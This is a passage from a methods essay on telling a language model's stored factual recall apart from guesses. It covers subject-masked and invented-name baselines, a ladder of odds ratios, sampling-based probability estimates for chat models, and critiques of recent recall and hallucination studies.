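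Because of the same gaps, PrISM's exact-recall group, which consists of real subjects, can include guesses. One of its published examples is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Japan". Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, so the name of this music genre is a clue to the answer, but no filter flagged it. Another example concerns Thomas Ong, a citizen of Singapore, where Ong is a common surname. The model may have stored both facts, but these examples don't show that it did.

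### Invented people and real substitutes

An experimenter can replace the subject with another that carries the same clues, without having to list them all. If the replacement is an invented person with a similar name, any advantage the real subject still has must come from something other than the features the two share.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, built such replacements for eight relations from LAMA's T-REx facts. They had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, invent names with a similar background to each real subject, such as an Australian-sounding name for the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. They then searched the Pile, the text on which the Pythia models were trained, for samples of the real and invented names. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, and the median invented name appeared at most twice. This is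 a stronger check than PrISM's search of Wikidata, which can't show whether a name occurs in a model's training text. But it requires access to that text, which companies rarely publish.

Replacing a real name with an invented one removes the model's familiarity with the name as well as the fact to be recalled. Srinivas and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a subject was real from Pythia's internal state at the last token of the subject's name. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, the classifiers generally scored above 0.90 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the models process familiar and unfamiliar names differently. A familiar name might make a model more confident in the answer that other clues suggest, and the comparison would include that confidence in its estimate of recall.

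Replacing the subject with other real subjects of the same type and background avoids this problem. For Peiper's birthplace, the experimenter would average the probability of "Victoria" over other Australian cyclists who are about equally well known. If "Victoria" is no more probable for Peiper than for them, there is no evidence that the model has stored Peiper's own birthplace. The substitutes need to include cyclists born outside Victoria, because otherwise a model that had stored every birthplace would show no difference between Peiper and the substitutes.

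### Answers about subjects that don't exist

Invented subjects are useful as a baseline only if the model answers questions about them, which most models do. Srinivas and colleagues found that Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-12B usually gave specific answers about invented subjects, even when a vaguer answer such as "a region in Australia" would have been safer. They then measured the probabilities that models assigned to ready-made completions of both kinds. The smaller Pythia models assigned higher probability to the vague completions, but the larger ones assigned higher probability to the specific completions, even when these were wrong and the vague ones were right.

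*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 non-existent terms and entities derived from real concepts. The average rate of made-up answers reached 86.7% in some cases, and even frontier models often answered instead of declining, especially when the prompt was worded as if the thing existed. Factual templates are always worded this way, since "Serok Nuvrome was born in" makes sense only if there is such a person.

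In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted three models to list every fact they could about 100 non-existent entities, such as the Valdora Strait and the U-Bahn Dresden. The prompt told the models to return an empty list for unknown subjects.

| Model | Entities with invented facts (of 100) | Facts in total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 |

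DeepSeek V3.2 gave about 45 facts for each entity it answered about, so a long, detailed answer is no sign that a model knows the subject. A model can also derive several plausible statements from the type and place in a name like "U-Bahn Dresden".

GPT-5.4 returned many empty lists, which could bias the baseline. If a model returns an empty list for most invented subjects, the others may be those with the strongest clues, and averaging over only those would make the baseline too high. The experimenter should therefore report how often the model returned an empty list.

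### Popularity as a proxy for learning

Page views are a common substitute for training-data counts, as in PrISM's popularity score. Thomas Ong (1,418) and the city of Palermo (34,273) score above its cut-off of 1,000, while the music label Sonar Kollektiv (215) scores below it.

Filtering subjects by a popularity score helps to exclude people about whom a model is unlikely to have learned anything. But a high score doesn't mean that the model has learned a particular fact about the person. The model may have read about a singer's albums many times but never about the singer's birthplace. Popular subjects also appear in more contexts, which gives a model more opportunities to form misleading associations with their names.

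Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found evidence of this in Llama-3-8B. They divided people into three groups by monthly page views. The share of correct answers rose from 5% in the least popular group to 52% in the most popular, and the share of wrong answers that depended strongly on the subject rose from 1% to 14%. The other wrong answers, which depended less on the subject, fell from 94% to 34%.

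### Wrong answers that depend on the subject

These errors are relevant to whether a large effect of the subject is evidence that an answer is true. Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They avoided relations such as citizenship, where superficial clues often reveal the answer.

To measure dependence on the subject, they ran each prompt twice, the second time blocking later tokens from attending to the subject's name, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions. They classed a wrong answer as an "associated hallucination" if the divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as an "unassociated hallucination" otherwise. Their example of an associated hallucination is "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace, and their example of an unassociated one is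 "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model knows nothing.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Wrong, associated | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Wrong, unassociated | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About 16% of Llama's errors depended on the subject more than its average correct answer did. The counts also give a rough estimate of how well dependence on the subject predicts that an answer is correct. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so suppose that about half of them, or 1,753, were above it. Then 55% of the answers above the threshold were correct, compared with 19% of those below. If anywhere from 40% to 60% of the correct answers were above the threshold, then 50% to 60% of the answers above it were correct.

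An answer that depends on the subject is therefore much more likely to be true, but in this test almost half of the strongly dependent answers were still wrong. The exact figures don't apply to the masked prompt, because blocking attention is a different intervention from replacing a name, and the divergence measures a change in the whole distribution, whereas ω concerns a single answer.

Other signals did not separate the associated errors from correct answers much better. Cheang and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama's internal state at the last token. These separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. Using the answer's probability instead gave 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, which is no better than chance. They also fine-tuned the model to refuse questions that had produced unassociated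 errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had previously answered correctly.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest, model-specific signal of correctness. On factual questions that one model got right and another got wrong, a model's own internal states predicted its correctness about 5% better than the other model's states did, which is too small an advantage to confirm that a single answer is correct.

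For the masked baseline, this means a high ω should never replace checking the model's answer against an answer key. Even when the answer is correct, the model may have relied on a loose association that happened to fit, such as answering "Chicago" if the question were where Obama worked.

### A ladder of baselines

The controls above can be combined by adding information about the subject one step at a time. Each prompt keeps what the previous one conveyed, so the change at each step measures what the new information contributed. For a question about an actor's native language, the four prompts could be:

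1. **No subject:** "The native language of ____ is"
2. **Type only:** "The native language of the actor is"
3. **Invented similar names:** "The native language of the actor [invented name] is", averaged over 50 names
4. **Real subject:** "The native language of the actor Jean Marais is"

The last two prompts keep the words "the actor". Without them, the third prompt would lose the profession, and restoring it would be counted as an effect of the fourth. The invented names should match the real one part by part. For Marais, each would combine a French first name with a French-looking surname, and for Ceccaldi, "Daniel" or a similar first name with an Italian-looking surname.

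Odds ratios are convenient here because they multiply. If $\mathrm{odds}_k$ is the odds of the answer under prompt *k*, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{odds}_4}{\mathrm{odds}_1}=\frac{\mathrm{odds}_2}{\mathrm{odds}_1}\times\frac{\mathrm{odds}_3}{\mathrm{odds}_2}\times\frac{\mathrm{odds}_4}{\mathrm{odds}_3}$$

The left-hand side is ω with the masked prompt as the baseline. The table applies this to the answer "French", using made-up probabilities for a model that answers correctly for both actors.

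| Prompt | Marais, probability | Marais, factor | Ceccaldi, probability | Ceccaldi, factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | .20 | | .20 | |
| Type only | .25 | 1.3 | .25 | 1.3 |
| Invented similar names | .80 | 12 | .04 | 0.125 |
| Real subject | .90 | 2.25 | .60 | 36 |
| All steps together | | 36 | | 6 |

With the masked prompt alone, the evidence of recall looks much stronger for Marais than for Ceccaldi. Marais has an ω of 36, well above the cut-off of 10 for a verdict of "recalled", while Ceccaldi's is 6, which is "undecided". The ladder shows stronger evidence for Ceccaldi. Most of the effect for Marais comes from having a French-looking name, and his own name adds only a factor of 2.25. The look of Ceccaldi's name divides the odds of "French" by eight, but something the model has learned about him more than makes up for it. The masked prompt understates the evidence for Ceccaldi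 because the misleading clue cancels much of the effect of that knowledge.

The average over invented names doesn't show how much they vary, so the experimenter should also count how many of the 50 score at least as high as the real subject. If 15 invented French actors score .90 or more, Marais's .90 is unremarkable. If none of Ceccaldi's substitutes comes near .60, chance differences between names probably don't explain his score.

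Even the last step can reflect more than the fact in question. A model may have learned that Ceccaldi appeared in French films and inferred the language from that. Running the prompt on Italian actors who worked in France would test this. If the model also answers "French" for them, it has probably learned where these people worked rather than their native language.

Marais's small factor doesn't show that the model lacks the fact either. Invented names already bring the probability to .80, so recall can raise it only a little. His birthplace, Cherbourg, would be a better test of what the model has stored about him, because a French name does little to narrow down the town. But that would test a different fact and wouldn't show whether the model recalled his native language.

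## Running the comparison on chat models that return only text

The calculations so far use probabilities, which many commercial chat models don't return. They also assume a model that continues a sentence, whereas a chat model answers a user. To run the comparison on such a chat model, the experimenter has to turn the masked prompt into a question and estimate the probabilities from the replies.

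Even when a developer has released the base version of a chat model, that version can't supply the prior, because instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) changes the model's answers. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* reports that tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 66% to 59% on prompts with four worked examples, and turned the model from underconfident to overconfident. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found a similar gap in a contest that asks for every correct object of a given subject and relation. Their base model scored 0.684 by completing text, while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat interface.

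### Wording the masked question

A chat model that receives "Where was this person born?" will probably ask who the person is. Some replies take this form even when the question gives a name. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, have a separate grade for replies such as "I don't know" and "I need more context". A masked question therefore has to make clear that it wants an answer anyway. Some possible wordings are:

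- "A person was born in a city. Name your best guess for the city."
- "An actor was born in a city. Name your best guess for the city."
- "Complete this sentence with the name of one city: He was born in the city of"
- "Serok Nuvrome was born in a city. Name your best guess for the city."

These wordings are untested, so the experimenter should try each one 50 times and count the refusals. The full question must use the same words, as in "Jean Marais was born in a city. Name your best guess for the city."

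Telling the model to guess can distort the estimated prior. Suppose a model would answer "French" for 60% of unfamiliar people and "English" for the other 40%. When asked for its best guess about one unnamed person, it may say "French" 95 times out of 100, because that is always the more likely answer. The estimated prior for "French" is then .95 instead of .60. If the model answers "French" with probability .98 for a real French speaker, the odds ratio ω falls from 33 to 2.6, and recall looks doubtful. For "English", the distortion raises ω instead. A probability of .40 for a real person equals the true prior, but against an estimated prior of .05 it gives an ω of 13, which passes the cut-off for recall.

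This risk is realistic because chat models tend to give uniform answers to open-ended questions. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jiang et al. (not the team that mined templates for LAMA), which found that the answers were very similar both within a model and across model families.

Instructions can also suppress answers. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models on questions without supplying any supporting facts. When the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, their F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was 0.035. A more permissive prompt raised it to 0.299 on the same questions.

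Using the same instruction in both questions removes part of the problem. The rest comes from the difference between an unnamed person and an unfamiliar one. The experimenter can check this difference by asking the question with a few hundred invented names. If the model answers "French" 95% of the time for the masked question and an average of 60% of the time for the invented names, the invented names are the better baseline.

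### Reasoning before the answer

Many chat models can reason in writing before they answer, which affects the two questions differently. For a real subject, reasoning can help the model recall the fact. *Thinking to Recall* took the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had listed while reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest back into the prompt. The added facts improved the model's answers even with reasoning switched off.

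With the subject masked, the model has no individual to recall facts about, so reasoning can only improve its guess, for example by working out which city is largest or which language has the most speakers. The experimenter should therefore run both questions without reasoning, then both with it, and report the results separately. If only one question allowed reasoning, the ratio would mix the effect of the name with the effect of reasoning.

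### Turning replies into answers

Scoring must treat "Paris, France" and "He was born in Paris" as the same answer. BELIEF-ICL, the version of the BELIEF benchmark for left-to-right models, splits the reply into words and reduces each to its dictionary form, so that "guitars" matches "a guitar". It also accepts aliases from Wikidata. It counts a reply as correct if the expected answer appears anywhere in it. This is risky for masked questions, because a reply like "perhaps London, Paris or New York" would match all three cities. Asking for one city and nothing else reduces the problem, and the experimenter can count any replies that still list several cities separately.

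Calderon and colleagues used another language model to grade replies. Two graders, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 98.2% of replies. But they judged only whether each reply was right. Estimating a prior requires the answer itself, so the grader would have to label every reply with a city, "other" or "declined".

Refusals need the same care as probability that falls outside a candidate set. If a model declines the masked question 90 times in 100, only ten replies remain for estimating the prior, and they may reflect sampling noise rather than a stable default. The experimenter can calculate each city's share of the replies that name a city, but should report the refusal rate alongside those shares.

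### Estimating probabilities by sampling

Asking the same question many times and counting the answers gives an estimate of their probabilities. BELIEF-ICL measures a model's confidence this way. For each of 10,000 full prompts, it records the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, then samples 100 replies from the model. The confidence is the share of those replies that match the first answer.

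The same procedure can estimate a prior if the prompt is a masked question. If an answer appears *k* times in *n* replies to the full question and *m* times in *M* replies to the masked one, the estimates are

$$\hat p=\frac{k}{n}, \qquad \hat q=\frac{m}{M}$$

The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, should be 1. Lower values overrepresent the most likely answer, and a temperature of 0 returns only that answer.

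Rare answers cause the most trouble. The chance that an answer with a prior of 1% never appears in 100 replies is

$$(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.37$$

In 37% of such runs, the estimated prior is zero and the ratio is infinite. The experimenter would need 299 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. Missing answers also make the distribution look narrower than it is, which inflates entropy-based measures such as BELIEF's bias level.

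A common remedy is to add one half to every count, which keeps the odds ratio finite:

$$\hat\omega=\frac{(k+\tfrac12)/(n-k+\tfrac12)}{(m+\tfrac12)/(M-m+\tfrac12)}$$

The table shows what this does when the true probabilities are .60 with the subject and .01 without it, which makes the true ω 149. Its values are based on the answer appearing in exactly 60 of 100 replies to the full question.

| Appearances in 100 masked replies | Chance of this result | ω without smoothing | ω with smoothing |
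|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | infinite | 300 |
| 1 | 37% | 149 | 99 |
| 2 | 18% | 74 | 59 |
| 3 | 6% | 49 | 42 |

Smoothing removes the infinity but not the uncertainty. The standard error of log ω is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k+\frac12}+\frac{1}{n-k+\frac12}+\frac{1}{m+\frac12}+\frac{1}{M-m+\frac12}}$$

For the first row, this gives a 95% interval from about 18 to 5,000. The verdict of "recalled" holds because the whole interval is above the cut-off of 10, but the estimate of 300 is very imprecise.

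Sampling more masked replies is the better remedy, and it takes few extra replies because every subject in a relation shares the same masked question. A test of 1,000 people with 100 replies each already takes 100,000 replies. Sampling another 2,000 for the masked question adds 2% to that total, and an answer the model gives 1% of the time should then appear about 20 times. The interval for ω shrinks to roughly 80–260.

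Uncertainty is harder to reduce for common answers because it comes from the full question, which the experimenter has to repeat for each subject. In the religion example, Subject C's verdict depended on whether the probability of "Christian" was .98 or .96. With 100 replies, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, too large to tell these apart. Bringing it below half a point would take about 1,000 replies.

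Some uses of the baseline need fewer replies. Constant-guess accuracy and the two-by-two table of overlaps require only the most frequent answer to each question. An average over real subjects can use a single reply per subject, since one reply about each of 1,000 people gives 1,000 draws from the average distribution.

Repetition by itself should not count as evidence of recall. Khalil and Mourad drew 64 to 256 outputs for each question and kept only the answers that recurred. This removes one-off guesses, but a default answer will recur as reliably as a stored fact.

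### Asking the model for the probabilities

Another approach is to ask the model to state the probabilities. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, used this to estimate log ratios with each answer's base rate in the denominator. They gave the model the input and a short list of possible answers, and asked it to divide 100% of the probability among them. The list included an "other" option so that the model didn't have to assign all the probability to the named answers. They asked for the base rate in a separate prompt, which contained a description of the task and a few examples from the dataset.

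Woodrow and Piech checked the estimates against human data, using 500 pairs from each of three datasets. In one, participants gave the first word that a cue brought to mind. They answered "shove" with "push" 94% of the time, although "push" makes up only 0.05% of all responses. The other two datasets contain emotion labels for online comments and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another.

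For the word associations, the rank correlation between stated and true base rates was 0.73 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.81 with GPT-5.2. A plainer prompt without examples reached 0.63 with both. The stated base rates were still the main weakness. When Woodrow and Piech replaced Claude's stated base rates with the true ones, the correlation for the full log ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on word associations and from 0.57 to 0.65 on emotions. The correlation hardly changed on the sentence judgements, which have only three possible labels.

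Averaging repeated answers doesn't help much. In ten runs on 50 word pairs, the conditional probabilities GPT-5.2 gave ranked the pairs similarly each time (an average correlation of 0.86) but agreed only moderately with the human data (0.43). Averaging the ten runs raised the correlation with the human data to just 0.44, so most of the error was systematic.

None of the three datasets tests factual recall. A more basic problem is that PromptNCE's base rate estimates how common an answer is in the data, not the model's object prior. A model could correctly state that 20% of the actors in a benchmark speak French and still answer "French" for 80% of unfamiliar actors. Sampling measures this tendency directly. Stated base rates are better for supplying the answer frequencies that the prior-shift rule needs.

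### How recent studies of recall deal with guessing

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguished facts that a model has stored, which they call encoded, from facts it can recall when asked. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it without reasoning after reading the preceding text of the article, about 100 words on average. For a fact to count as known, the model had to answer all four questions about it correctly, two asking for the object and two for the subject. The model answered each question eight times and had to be right in more than half of the replies that the grader could mark.

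The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Less popular facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-viewed.

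The study limits guessing without using a masked baseline. A language model chose facts that it rated as hard to guess, and requiring correct answers in both directions rules out most default answers that happen to be right. A model that always answers "Manchester" might name the right city for a band, but that wouldn't help it name the band. The encoding figure is less protected against guessing, because success on either of two tasks is enough and the article's text contains many clues. Removing the subject's name from that text would not be enough, since details such as a band's other members could still identify the subject. A masked version would have to reduce the passage to something like "A Scottish band formed in Glasgow with the bassist".

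A baseline matters most for the study's explanation of the reversal curse, a model's difficulty with questions that reverse a fact. Models did worse on reversed questions than on forward ones when they had to produce the answer, but about as well or better when they chose from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association and fail only to recall it. But *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* cites earlier evidence that models beat chance when they see only the options, and *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* identifies popularity as one cue. The correct answer to a reversed question is often the title of a Wikipedia article, so it may be better known than the alternatives. Giving the models the options without the question would show how much this helps.

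Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall grows with model size and with the amount written about a topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated service checked 8,913 references against databases. For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19)$$

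Here *P* is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the fitted values), *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation, and topic frequency explained another 18%. By this formula, having ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model.

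The comparison has no control for guessing. A model is unlikely to invent a title that happens to exist, but it can fall back on a famous work or a common name. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book with different years. Because the score also depends on relevance, it penalises these defaults more on narrow topics than on broad ones. Part of the effect of topic frequency could therefore come from well-known works that suit any broad topic. One way to estimate that part would be to ask for ten references without naming a topic and count how many reappear in the topic lists.

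Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal and conversational versions of their questions in 104 tests. In *Memory vs. Context?*, wording changed the results by up to 95 percentage points. That experiment put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital in five ways. Qwen3-14B gave the true capital in 0% of cases when asked a plain question and in 95% when given a sentence to complete that began "Of course". The two findings don't conflict, because *Memory vs. Context?* tested whether the model followed the prompt or its memory, not whether it could recall the fact.

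No default city could be correct for most of the 218 countries in that experiment, so guessing explains little of the 95 points. Guessing matters more in the paper's measurements without false statements, which include athletes' sports and official languages. Even small models preferred the right answer to a random alternative at least 50% of the time. 50% is chance level, though the paper treats this result as a sign of stored knowledge. A common answer such as "English" would often beat a random language even if the prompt named no country, so the right comparison is a masked run.

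In July, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning against priors in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. More reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors from 23.9% to 6.2%, but slightly increased Gemini's. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

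The models also answered separate questions that tested whether they knew the deciding facts. In 61% of its errors, Claude with little reasoning had answered both of these questions correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to strong associations from training that override the deciding fact. A simple preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors, because the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions but in only 45–57% of the errors.

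The separate questions control for missing knowledge, but not for a model's default preference for one of the two names. Hu and colleagues also didn't measure how often the associations occur in training text. A masked version would remove the description and offer the same two names. If a model still chose the wrong scientist in most of the questions it had failed, a preference between the names could explain the errors. If it had no such preference, the description must have triggered the wrong association.

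A brief search found no study that applies the subject-masked comparison to the frontier models of 2026. The closest study on open models is *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which compares a model's scores for an answer with their average over many contexts. For Qwen3 models, this average favoured the wrong answer the model had chosen in 75–85% of failures. The average also correlated with word frequency, but removing the component linked to frequency recovered the right answer in only about 1% of failures.

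The closest test to a subject-masked baseline on frontier models is a guessing test in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026). Six models answered questions about a collection of documents without seeing the documents, with instructions to guess when uncertain. They were right 11.2% of the time on average. The questions still contained the names, so the 11.2% includes both facts the models recalled from training and lucky guesses.
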